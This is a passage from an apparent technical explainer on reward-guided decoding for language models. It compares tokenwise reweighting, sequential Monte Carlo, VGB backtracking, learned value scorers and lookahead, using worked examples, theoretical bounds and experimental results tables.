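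Networks generalise and may score unfamiliar prefixes sensibly, so Rohatgi and colleagues trained small networks on the three-letter task to see whether the drift was an artefact of their hand-made scorer. Plain reweighting with the trained scores still ended up further from the target than the decoder that could delete tokens, and the gap widened with length.

Some training methods estimate the right quantity directly. Zhu and Lu describe one that trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target responses from those of base-model responses. If the training set contains equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds estimate the ratio above. For example, a prefix that begins 6 per cent of target responses and 2 per cent of base-model responses should get three times the prompt's score. Another method, contrastive twist learning, adjusts the scores until reweighting the base model's prefixes reproduces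 the target's. Both methods train on prefixes that the steered decoder is likely to reach. But both need samples from the target, which are hard to get for the prompts that most need steering, so developers have to approximate them.

### What a good scorer saves

With such demanding requirements, a developer might prefer to score only finished responses. How much that costs depends on what Rohatgi and colleagues call coverage. **Sequence-level coverage** is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any whole response:

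C_seq = the maximum of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y.

**Token-level coverage**, C_tok, is the largest factor by which the probability of any next token rises, given the text so far. In the three-letter task, C_tok is 1.5, and sequence-level coverage, C_seq, is 1.5^H for a text of H letters. For 100 letters, C_seq is about 4 × 10^17.

Sampling whole responses and rejecting the bad ones takes about C_seq attempts, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method without a prefix scorer can do much better in general. With exact prefix scores, rejection at each token takes about C_tok attempts per token, or 150 in all for 100 letters. This saving disappears when every good response needs one very unlikely token. If the base model gives that token a probability of one in a million, C_tok is also about a million, and the decoder has to score the whole vocabulary to find it.

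Using a faulty scorer less often reduces the drift but requires more sampling, by an amount that depends on coverage. Suppose the decoder in the three-letter task samples blocks of ten letters and reweights by the score at the end of each block. The 10 per cent error now affects only the last letter of each block. At 10,000 letters the surplus of a's falls from 238 to 24, less than half a standard deviation. Late scores also do less harm, because the score at the end of a block reflects all but its last digit. But the number of draws needed for each block kept grows exponentially with block length. A block of ten letters has a coverage of 1.5^10, so the decoder has to draw about 60 blocks for each one it keeps, compared with fewer than two attempts per letter when it samples letter by letter.

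In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study a simpler scorer, a perfect checker that returns yes if a prefix has a valid completion and no otherwise. One of their tasks is the knapsack problem. Each digit of the response shows whether one weight from a given list is included (1) or left out (0), and the included weights must add up to a given total. With weights 4, 7, 9 and 12 and a total of 20, the only valid response is 1110. Checking a finished response takes a few additions, but finding a valid one is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every list.

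With the checker, the decoder needs at most two checks per digit. It tries 0 as the first digit, and the checker rejects it because no combination of 7, 9 and 12 adds up to 20. The decoder then writes 1 and moves on. However, each check requires solving a knapsack problem, so the difficulty has moved from the decoder to the scorer. This helps only if a developer can build or train the scorer at a reasonable cost.

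Their other task is hard because the base model's possible outputs are unknown. The model writes D − 1 random digits and then a last digit that makes the number of 1s odd. After one hidden string of D − 1 digits, it instead makes the number even. A valid response must have an even number of 1s and be something the model could write, so only the hidden string leads to one. Botta and colleagues prove that the number of calls to the model grows like 2^(D−1), because trying any other string gives no clue to the hidden one. A checker that tested only for an even number of 1s would not help, since any unfinished prefix can still be made even. It would also need information about what this model can write.

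Botta and colleagues assume a perfect checker in their proofs, but they note that a trained one will make mistakes, probably more on prefixes unlike its training data. In their experiments with Python test cases, a trained checker classified 96 per cent of held-out prefixes correctly. At that rate it would be wrong about 15 times in a completion of 384 tokens, the longest they allowed. Their decoder could delete and rewrite text only four times per completion, so each false alarm it acted on wasted one of those chances. When it acted only on scores below 0.1, 71.4 per cent of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 67.6 per cent when it acted on any score below 0.5.

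## Correcting the score with resampling and backtracking

A decoder that never revises its text must commit to each choice as soon as it scores the prefix. Two methods delay that commitment until the outcome evaluator has scored finished text. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many drafts at once and chooses between them at the end, while VGB develops one draft but can erase tokens. With either method, a flawed prefix score mainly adds computation, because the final decision about what to return depends on the outcome evaluator.

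### Sequential Monte Carlo

According to *Sampling for Quality* (2026), sequential Monte Carlo began in the 1990s as the particle filter, a statistical method in which a "particle" is one guess among many. Lew and colleagues used it to steer language models, with drafts as the particles. Each round has three steps:

1. Extend every draft by a token, or a block, from the base model.
2. Weight each draft by its new score divided by its old score.
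3. Draw a new set of drafts of the same size, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

In the last round, exp(r/β) replaces the new score, and the decoder returns one finished draft, chosen with probability proportional to its final weight.

Take the A/B example again, where A ends at 1 or 0 and B always ends at 0.4. With β = 0.2, the correct multipliers are 30.5 for A and 7.4 for B, but suppose the scorer gives 10 to A and 20 to B, the wrong order. With four drafts, one run might go like this:

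| Draft | Score | Chance in each draw | Copies drawn | Outcome score | Final weight per copy | Chance of being returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 148/10 = 14.8 | 93% |
| A | 10 | 1/6 | 0 | – | – | – |
| B | 20 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.4 | 7.4/20 = 0.37 | 5% |
| B | 20 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.4 | 7.4/20 = 0.37 | 2% |

The division by the old score corrects the scorer's mistake. A draft that opened with A was half as likely to survive as one that opened with B, but dividing by 10 instead of 20 gives its ending twice the weight. The same thing happens over any number of rounds. The weights along a draft multiply to

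S(y_1)/S(prompt) × S(y_1:2)/S(y_1) × … × exp(r/β)/S(y_1:H−1) = exp(r/β)/S(prompt),

and every intermediate score cancels. As the number of drafts grows, the share of returned responses that open with A approaches 80 per cent, as in the target distribution. (The scorer must not give zero to a prefix that can still end well, since no later weight can bring that prefix back.)

### What a poor prefix score costs

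Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the best intermediate score is E[exp(r/β) | prefix], the same multiplier that makes tokenwise reweighting exact. With this score, the surviving drafts at every length look like the openings of responses from the target distribution, so the last round has little left to correct. The "twist" in the title is a learned estimate of this score. Among other uses, they tested it for drawing undesirable outputs that a pretrained model rarely produces by itself but that developers need for safety testing.

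The decoder needs more drafts when the score is poor. The good ending after A makes up 78 per cent of the target distribution. With four drafts and the flawed scores above, 75 per cent of runs never draft that ending, so the decoder can't return it. With exact scores, 54 per cent of runs still miss it. With 20 drafts, about 26 per cent of runs miss it using the flawed scores and 3 per cent using the exact ones.

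Copying creates a further problem, because after a few rounds many of the drafts have the same opening. Suppose eight drafts attempt a mathematics problem and only one has set up the equation correctly. If that draft scores 0.3 and the others score 0.6, there is a 58 per cent chance that the next draw will leave no copies of it. Every remaining draft then has the equation wrong, so the final weights can't be used to select a correct answer. Even with equal scores, any given draft has a 34 per cent chance of disappearing in one draw. Zhao and colleagues mention a common precaution, which is to resample only when the weights have become uneven.

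*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes premature exploitation to overconfident process reward models, which give extreme scores to early steps that reveal little about the final answer. Its remedy, entropic particle filtering, is meant to keep the drafts varied for longer. On AIME 2025 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it beat the ordinary method at every number of drafts tested.

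Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the returned response and the target by

√(C_tok/N) · (H + the sum over prefix lengths of √χ²),

where N is the number of drafts, C_tok is token-level coverage, and χ² is their measure of scoring error at each length. For exact scores, 100 tokens and C_tok = 1.5, this guarantees a distance of 0.1 only with 1.5 million drafts. The true requirement is probably far lower, but they prove that even with exact scores it can grow at least like √H.

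This is surprising because tokenwise reweighting with exact scores needs only one draft. But sequential Monte Carlo samples tokens from the unsteered base model and selects among the drafts afterwards. In the three-letter task, where any *c* makes a draft fail, the probability that four drafts all write *c* at the same step is 1/81. Over 100 letters, this causes 71 per cent of runs to fail.

A better version draws each token from the reweighted probabilities instead. A draft's weight is then the average score of its extensions under the base model, divided by the draft's own score. For a self-consistent scorer, this weight is always 1, so nothing needs correcting until the final round.

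Resampling depends only on relative weights, so a run in which every draft is bad still returns a response, just as a run of good drafts does. Golowich and colleagues also show how to correct for this using the average weight in each round, which differs between the two cases. The decoder multiplies these averages together, accepts the run with probability proportional to the product, and otherwise starts again. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of drafts N, rather than as 1/√N, provided every prefix score is within a constant factor of the correct one.

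### Particle filtering on mathematics problems

In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler particle filter to mathematics. Each round adds one step to every draft solution, and a process reward model scores the text so far. The chance of copying a draft is proportional to e raised to its score. If scores range from 0 to 1, the best draft is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be copied as the worst, whereas beam search would drop the worst outright. They argue that this milder preference for high-scoring drafts protects the search from errors in the scorer.

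Their method lacks the correction described above. It weights drafts by their current score rather than by the change in score, and it doesn't check finished drafts against an answer key, so early scoring errors never cancel. With more drafts, the output approaches a distribution defined by the process reward model's step scores, which may differ from the distribution of the base model's correct solutions.

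It still worked well. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and, in brackets, the number of AIME 2024 problems solved out of 30. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of 64 solutions. DVTS is a form of beam search that explores several separate trees.

| Model | One attempt | Weighted best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% (0) | 47.8% (1) | 52.8% (2) | 59.6% (3) |
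| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% (2) | 59.0% (3) | 65.7% (4) | 74.4% (5) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% (3) | 82.8% (4) | 83.4% (5) | 85.4% (7) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% (5) | 84.6% (6) | 85.4% (6) | 87.0% (7) |

With the Llama models, DVTS needed 4 to 16 times the budget to match particle filtering. With the Qwen models, particle filtering's advantage was about two points on MATH500, and the AIME differences were one or two problems. The size of the advantage also depends on the baseline. Plain best-of-64 with Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.6 per cent in the particle filtering experiments, but 72.6 per cent in Chatziveroglou's experiments with A* search.

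A higher average could hide problems on which the method does worse. Golowich and colleagues checked for this by running each MATH500 problem 100 times with 32 drafts and returning the highest-scored solution. On the vast majority of problems, the filter was at least as accurate as best-of-32.

### VGB, a walk that can erase

In sequential Monte Carlo, a mistake that every draft shares is permanent. VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which Rohatgi and colleagues introduced, can go back and remove it. From any prefix, the decoder either erases the last token or adds a new one. The weights of these moves are

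- S(prefix) for erasing the last token, and
- π_ref(token | prefix) · S(prefix + token) for adding each possible token.

The decoder rescales the weights to sum to 1 and picks a move at random. At the prompt it can only add, and at a finished response it can only erase. (In the version they analyse, the decoder also does nothing half the time, a technical device that makes the walk settle down.)

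With the flawed scores of 10 for A and 20 for B, VGB still writes B first two times in three. But from B, erasing has a weight of 20 and finishing a weight of only 7.4, so the decoder erases B 73 per cent of the time. From A, erasing has a weight of 10, the good ending 29.7 and the bad ending 0.8, so it erases A only 25 per cent of the time. In general, the decoder is likely to erase the last token of a prefix whose extensions score worse than the prefix did, so it can correct a choice using information that becomes available one token later.

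To see why the finished responses come out in the right proportions, picture the prefixes as a tree and give the link between a prefix and each extension the weight

π_ref(whole extended prefix) · S(extended prefix).

Multiplying each move's weight at a prefix by the base model's probability of that prefix gives the weight of the link the move uses. This weight is the same in both directions, so VGB is a random walk that follows each link with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, the walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there.

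A finished response has only one link. If the decoder scores the response with its true outcome, the link's weight is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is proportional to the response's probability in the target distribution. Errors in the intermediate scores change how much time the walk spends on unfinished text, but not the relative probabilities of finished responses. In the example, the links to the two endings after A have weights of 14.8 and 0.4, and the link to the one ending after B has a weight of 3.7, so A gets its correct share of 80 per cent.

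Sinclair and Jerrum (1989) devised the walk for a uniform base model and pass-or-fail outcomes. They used it to show that a program that can roughly count a problem's solutions can also sample them almost uniformly.

### Two guarantees and their cost in steps

The first guarantee assumes exact outcome scores for finished responses and intermediate scores that are all within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct ones. After about

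H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the walk's finished responses are within a total variation distance δ of the target. The walk may be at an unfinished prefix when it stops, and the chance of finding it at a finished response may be as low as 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Repeating the walk until it stops at a finished response raises the cost to about H³ steps. Making it linger at finished responses brings the cost back to H².

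The H² factor appears even when the scorer is perfect. With exact scores, the weight for erasing a token equals the total weight for adding one, so the decoder erases half the time. A walk that is equally likely to go forward or back needs about H² steps to travel a distance H. For 1,000 tokens, that is about a million steps, compared with 1,000 for tokenwise reweighting. Scores that are off by a factor of 2 multiply the bound by 16.

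The second guarantee covers scores that are accurate only on average over the target's prefixes, and it doesn't need the true outcome. It promises only that most of the target's responses do not become much too rare, and the bound on the number of steps is about

H⁵ · (1 + ε)⁶ / δ⁴,

where δ is the share of the target's probability that the guarantee leaves out. For H = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is at least 10¹⁴. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to reduce the power of H, so the result shows that the cost needn't grow exponentially, not that the method is affordable under this condition.

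Under the same average condition, but with exact outcome scores, Golowich and colleagues prove that sequential Monte Carlo comes close to the target in total variation, which is a stronger guarantee. The number of drafts it needs grows like H². A computer can extend all the drafts in parallel, so the response takes H rounds, whereas VGB must make its moves one after another. They also prove that the number of drafts must grow at least somewhat with length for any method that chooses which drafts to keep without looking at later scores.

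VGB also has to erase everything after an early mistake before it can erase the mistake itself. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* removes this restriction for models that fill in text in any order. Its decoder can erase any block, and a setting makes the decoder favor erasures that leave higher-scored text. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that the original VGB belongs to a broader family of walks that can rewind to earlier text.

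### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues save time in their experiments by stopping at the first finished response. The proof doesn't cover this shortcut, and it can change the result. In the A/B example with the flawed scores, stopping early gives A a share of 58 per cent, which is better than the 33 per cent from tokenwise reweighting but well short of 80.

On the three-letter task, VGB, a decoder that can delete tokens, stayed closer to the target than tokenwise reweighting did when both used trained scorers. The strings had 5 to 10 letters, short enough to compare the output with the exact target. The scorers were trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 samples, and both decoders used the true outcome for the last letter. VGB's step count grew roughly with the square of the string length when the scorer had plenty of training data, and could grow considerably faster when it had little.

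**The bracket grammar.** A string is valid if every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on valid strings of 32 brackets, 80 per cent of them square. Given a prefix made only of round brackets, the model completed it correctly 2.8 per cent of the time. The table shows the results of 3,000 attempts per method, without a check on the finished strings.

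| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Tokenwise reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise selection, 8 candidates of one symbol | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Blockwise selection was more accurate than VGB and took a third of the steps, but it kept producing the same few strings. VGB's outputs were both accurate and varied. Adding momentum, which makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, kept most of that advantage with a fifth of the computation.

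A developer who can check finished strings could instead repeat tokenwise reweighting until a string passes. This would take about 29 steps per correct string, compared with about 420 for VGB, and give nearly as much variety. VGB's remaining advantage is that it samples strings at closer to the right frequencies. On 12 unfamiliar prefixes, with a true check at the end, its average error in the positions of opening brackets was 0.25, against 0.39 for tokenwise reweighting. VGB with momentum was no better than tokenwise reweighting on this measure. Sampling whole strings from the base model until one passes has no such error and needs no scorer. It took about 600 steps on average, against 416 for VGB, but took fewer steps than VGB on two of the 12 prefixes.

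A language model with half a billion parameters wrote Python tests for a function that appends an item to a list. Both decoders used a true validity check at the end. VGB came closer to the correct distribution of list lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for the other decoder. The two did not differ reliably in the types of object in the lists or in the share of distinct tests, which was 37 per cent for both.

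VGB's accuracy also depended on the scorer's input. VGB beat tokenwise reweighting when the scorer received the model's internal activations averaged over all the tokens written so far, but it lost this advantage when the scorer received only the last token's activations. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that the last token's activations mostly reflect recent text.

**Avoiding the letter "e".** This task used no trained scorer. The same model had to write 32 tokens without an "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. The score was zero for any prefix that contained an "e" and α^(tokens remaining) for any other, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. All permitted siblings get the same score, so tokenwise reweighting reduces to masking and α has no effect on it. In VGB, α sets how readily the decoder erases. If a share q of the base model's probability falls on tokens without an "e", the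 chance of erasing is

α/(α + q).

With α = 0.3, this is 25 per cent when q = 0.9 and 86 per cent when q = 0.05. The decoder therefore backtracks from phrases that nearly force an "e", whereas masking continues from them, and in one sample it produced a sentence about buying "two hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of α, and a larger language model gave them higher probability. This gap in probability widened as the text grew from 8 to 32 tokens, but VGB's win rate in GPT-4o-mini's judgments stopped improving at 16.

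### Text that the decoder can no longer take back

Both methods need a trustworthy score for finished text. A grammar checker or a set of program tests can provide one, but a student who asks for help with a mathematics problem doesn't supply an answer to check the solution against. The particle filters on MATH500 therefore had to use the process reward model to score finished solutions too, and neither resampling nor backtracking can correct a mistake in that final score.

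Resampling and backtracking also require discarding text, which an application can't do once it has shown that text to the user. In sequential Monte Carlo, later rounds can't change an opening that all the drafts share, so an application could safely display it. But the decoder also can't correct errors in that opening, and the drafts may not share one until late in the response. VGB may erase any token until it stops, so an application that displayed the first 50 tokens and then forbade the decoder to erase them would lose the guarantee for those 50. Later backtracking could correct only what followed. Holding the text back until the end preserves the guarantee, but the user waits for the whole response, as with best-of-K.

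## Learned scorers and lookahead in experiments

When an application shows text to the user as the model writes it, the decoder has to rely mostly on the prefix score. To get this score, a developer can train a network in advance to predict how a prefix will end, or the decoder can sample a few continuations from the base model and score them. The network needs a lot of training data but takes little compute to run. Sampling continuations requires no training, but the decoder has to generate new ones at every choice.

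### Learning an average from single outcomes

The simplest way to train a scorer is regression on the scores of finished responses. CD-FUDGE does this by labeling every prefix of a sampled response with that response's final score.

These labels look poor. In the A/B example, A's label is 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, never the correct average of 0.2. But if the network gives A the score V, its average squared error is

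0.2 · (1 − V)² + 0.8 · V² = (V − 0.2)² + 0.16,

which is lowest at V = 0.2. The 0.16 comes from the randomness of the endings, and no scorer can remove it. Mudgal and colleagues use the same idea to prove that training on single outcomes converges to a stationary point of the loss one would get by training on exact average values. With limited data, the randomness still leaves errors in the scores.

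### The controlled-decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model, with scorers fine-tuned from the same model. The three tasks were to make replies longer, make them more helpful and harmless, and write better summaries. For the last two, a larger PaLM 2 model judged whether the steered response beat the base model's. They compared methods at equal KL divergence from the base model, and only up to a divergence of 10, because steered text beyond that showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

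The claim that blockwise selection can match best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates rests on the length task. There, drawing 6 candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50, a saving of about eight times. The formula they use for KL divergence helps to explain this. Choosing the best of K candidates moves the output from the base model by at most

log K − (K − 1)/K.

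That is 2.93 for K = 50 and 0.96 for K = 6. Blockwise selection allows this amount at every block, so three blocks with K = 6 allow 2.88 in total. Several small selections can therefore have the same effect as one large one, provided the scorer picks the right blocks. Length is probably an easy case, since a decoder can lengthen a reply just by avoiding blocks that end it.

Results on the other tasks were weaker. For helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise reweighting improved little on the baselines. Blockwise selection improved the replies substantially but didn't match best-of-K, either on this task or on summaries.

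It's hard to tell why best-of-K beat blockwise selection, because it had two advantages. It ranked finished responses, and it used the reward model itself, while blockwise selection used a scorer trained to predict the reward model's scores. On held-out pairs of finished responses, the reward model gave the higher score to the one people preferred 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for the two learned scorers. Ranking finished responses with a learned scorer would have separated the two advantages.

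The comparison between the two training methods is cleaner because both scorers were used in the same decoder. On the length task, blockwise selection matched best-of-K with CD-Q, which learns from the scores of one-token extensions. It did much worse with CD-FUDGE, which learns from single outcomes. Mudgal and colleagues found that CD-FUDGE's length predictions were much noisier and suspect that this was the cause. Tokenwise reweighting worked well with either scorer. Noise plausibly hurts blockwise selection more because a decoder that keeps only the highest-scored block will often keep one whose score is too high by chance.

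Two other tests compared blockwise selection with best-of-K using the same amount of generated text. On length, blockwise selection beat best-of-K applied to a DPO-trained model at K = 4, 8 and 16. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods tied when both started from the DPO-trained model with K = 4. Blockwise selection could also show its first words much sooner.

Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues didn't try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because longer blocks would have lost the efficiency advantage over best-of-K.

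When the scorers were used with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, blockwise selection performed on par with best-of-K on both length and helpfulness. In principle, a score that estimates the average value of completions is correct only for the model that writes them. These models came from one family, so their typical completions may have been similar enough for the scorers to remain useful.

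Steering toward helpful and harmless replies also made them longer. When the decoder subtracted a length score to keep replies at their usual length, the win rate fell, so some of the original helpfulness gain came with extra length.

### Training toward the best next token

Rashid and colleagues wanted a scorer that estimates the best-case value, and their 2025 method, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), trains a network with two losses in turn. One is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of finished responses. The other is

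½ · (V(prefix) − the highest V(prefix + token) over all next tokens)².

The second loss only passes the scores of finished responses backwards, one token at a time, and contains no information about preferences. The paper proves that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix will score higher than a prefix of the best response.

An ordinary reward model would need a separate call for every token in the vocabulary to find this maximum. FaRMA's network instead returns scores for all possible next tokens in one call, much as a language model returns their probabilities. This makes the training possible and speeds up the decoder.

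The table gives average rewards from a separate reward model, with total generation time in brackets. The summaries came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the dialogue from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Method | 100 summaries | 50 dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.98 (2 min) | 1.18 (2 min) |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 (29 min) | 1.24 (27 min) |
| ARGS | 1.46 (32 min) | 1.41 (26 min) |
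| PARGS | 1.56 (31 min) | 1.63 (31 min) |
| CARDS | 1.73 (17 min) | 1.92 (20 min) |
| FaRMA | 2.05 (5 min) | 1.80 (5 min) |
| Model retrained with DPO | 2.08 (2 min) | 1.73 (2 min) |

FaRMA saves a lot of time by making fewer model calls, about 107 per summary against 657 for ARGS. The differences in reward are less certain, since the standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19. FaRMA clearly beat controlled decoding on both tasks, but its lead over PARGS on dialogue could be due to chance. CARDS scored higher than FaRMA on dialogue, but its replies varied very little. Ten CARDS replies to the same prompt averaged 0.86 on ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, against 0.24 for FaRMA.

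FaRMA and controlled decoding differ in target, network and training data, so these results don't show that the best-case value is the better target. To isolate the effect of the target, one could train FaRMA's network on the same data toward the average of the next tokens' scores, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and compare it with the original.

I would not assume that the maximum would perform best, because it tends to pick scores that are too high. Suppose 50,000 next tokens are equally good, and the network's scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will then be about 0.4 too high, and it becomes the training target for the prefix. The target for the prefix one token shorter can include this error and add another.

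### Searching through long solutions

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and it is often unclear where one step ends and the next begins. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a scorer that works at any token.

The researchers started with about 50,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek models of four sizes wrote 14 solutions to each problem. They cut each solution at four random points, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finished it once from each point. After filtering, this gave 2.5 million labelled examples containing over 30 billion tokens. The scorer, also with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict whether each completion would be correct, wrong or too long to finish. Its score is the predicted probability of "correct", so it estimates the average value of the smallest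 model's completions.

The filtering removed every problem on which all 56 completions failed, about a tenth of the total. This probably makes the scores too high on very hard problems. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 1 per cent, all 56 completions fail 57 per cent of the time and the problem is dropped. The problems like this that remain have an average success rate of 2.3 per cent in the data. This bias matters little for choosing between siblings, because they share a problem, but it would matter for a threshold.

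The decoder worked in blocks of 4,096 tokens. It extended each draft in two ways and kept the higher-scoring half. At the end, it chose the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their scores. Scoring added well under 1 per cent to the computation, because the decoder called the scorer only once per block.

The table shows average accuracy on four high-school mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, with a budget of 256 per problem.

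| Scorer | Weighted vote only | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' value model (1.5B) | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Bradley–Terry model, same data (1.5B) | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model (7B) | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model (7B) | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A single attempt scored 19.4 per cent, and an unweighted vote among 256 attempts scored 39.7 per cent. Of the 26.3 points between a single attempt and the full method, 20.3 came from sampling many solutions and voting, which needs no scorer. Weighting the votes added 3.5 points, and using the scores during generation added another 2.5. The two methods compared in that last step have reported margins of error of 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the 2.5-point gain is fairly uncertain.

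The last column compares the scorers at an equal search budget. The fairest comparison is between the value model and the Bradley–Terry model, which have the same size and training data. The value model led by 3.4 points. The two process reward models are larger, but their developers trained them on different data, so their lower scores don't show that step labels are worse in general.

With larger models writing the solutions, Wang and colleagues compared the full method only with an unweighted vote. The gain was 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 solutions, but only 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter model with 64. On one of the four competitions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6 per cent with search and 67.0 per cent without it. The larger model may have benefited less because the scores predict how the smallest model would finish, or because it had half as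 many solutions. These results can't separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues collected their data once. The iterative method of Liu and colleagues collects new responses from the steered decoder after each round of training, so its target moves toward the value under steering. Because each round also adds data and training, a better result in a later round could reflect either the better target or the additional data, unless the first-round scorer is trained on the same number of responses.

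### The price of a rollout

Instead of using a trained scorer, a decoder can sample rollouts from each candidate and compare their success rates. These estimates are unbiased if the rollouts reach the end and the outcome evaluator is correct, but telling similar candidates apart takes many rollouts.

Suppose two siblings have success rates near 0.5 that differ by 0.05. With n rollouts from each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 · 0.25/n). For the true difference to equal two standard errors,

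0.05 = 2 · √(0.5/n), so n = 800.

Choosing between the two siblings then takes 1,600 rollouts, 800 from each, and the decoder still picks the worse one about 2 per cent of the time. With 8 rollouts from each, it picks the better one only 58 per cent of the time, and with 2 from each, 54 per cent. Halving the gap between the siblings quadruples the number of rollouts needed for the same accuracy. A gap of 0.2 needs only 50 from each.

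A wrong choice between two such siblings lowers the success rate by only 0.05. A developer might reasonably ignore one such loss, but losses can add up over the many choices in a long response.

The examples in Wang and colleagues' training set average about 12,000 tokens. At that length, 1,600 rollouts would take about 19 million tokens, so the number of tokens in the whole training set would be enough for only about 1,600 comparisons at this level of precision. A learned scorer can use its data more efficiently because it pools outcomes from similar prefixes. Theirs was trained on only one completion from each cut point, yet it could score prefixes of new problems. However, a learned scorer's errors are systematic, so running it again won't reduce them, whereas adding rollouts makes a rollout estimate more accurate.

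### Four kinds of lookahead

Cheaper lookahead uses a few short continuations. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in _NEUROLOGIC A*esque Decoding_, applied this to text that must contain certain words. Their decoder is a beam search that ranks each prefix by

log-probability of the text so far + the best estimate of the future among its continuations.

The name refers to A*, but the estimate is not admissible, and the search discards prefixes as any beam search does.

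They describe four ways to produce the continuations:

- **Greedy** lookahead writes one continuation, taking the likeliest token each time.
- **Soft** lookahead also follows one path, but it feeds the model a weighted mixture of tokens at each step instead of a single token. A temperature setting controls how even the mixture is.
- **Beam** lookahead runs a short beam search and keeps several likely continuations.
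- **Sampled** lookahead draws continuations at random from the model, so it can include less likely ones.

The decoder checks each position in the continuation and takes the highest probability the model gives the required word, even if the continuation never contains that word. In one of the paper's examples, the text must include "snow", and the model gives "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for "summer" and 0.2 for "winter", and the highest probability of "snow" over the next few tokens is 0.01 after "summer" and 0.2 after "winter". With equal weight on past and future, the decoder compares 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.004 with 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 and picks "winter".

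The main test was CommonGen, in which the model must write a plausible sentence using a given set of words. The baseline was the same decoder without lookahead. The table shows the share of required words that appeared, the overlap with human-written sentences (BLEU-4) and the overall human rating.

| Language model and decoder | Words included | BLEU-4 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, no lookahead | 97.7% | 26.7 | 2.50 |
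| Fine-tuned GPT-2, greedy | 97.8% | 28.2 | 2.59 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, sampled | 97.7% | 27.9 | 2.58 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, beam | 97.6% | 28.2 | 2.60 |
| Ordinary GPT-2, no lookahead | 96.7% | 24.7 | 2.50 |
| Ordinary GPT-2, greedy | 97.1% | 28.6 | 2.70 |

Lookahead improved the sentences but barely changed how many of the required words appeared, because the baseline already included nearly all of them. Asked to use "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", the baseline wrote "Piece of wood used for cutting", while the decoder with lookahead wrote about a man cutting wood with a circular saw. Looking ahead along several continuations worked no better than along one greedy continuation, so most of the benefit came from lookahead itself rather than the number of continuations.

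These comparisons keep the language model and the constraints fixed, but not the amount of computation. Lu and colleagues tried only greedy lookahead with ordinary GPT-2 to limit computation. A baseline with a wider beam and the same total computation would show how much of the improvement came from lookahead.

### Where lookahead stops

A short lookahead leaves out everything after its last token. In the tenant's message to the landlord, twenty more tokens of polite opening don't show whether the message will include a request for the deposit. To determine this, a decoder must either continue to the end or use a prefix scorer to estimate the rest from where the lookahead stops.

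Adding lookahead to a scorer helps only if its later scores are better than its earlier ones. For an exactly self-consistent scorer, the average score after ten more tokens from the base model equals the current score, so sampling those tokens adds noise but no information. By contrast, looking one token ahead would fix the scorer described earlier whose scores were correct but one token late.

Around 1980, Dana Nau proved that looking further ahead can make a game-playing program choose worse moves. Such a program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of the resulting positions and works back to the present, assuming that each player picks the best move. Nau described an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. This effect is known as lookahead pathology.

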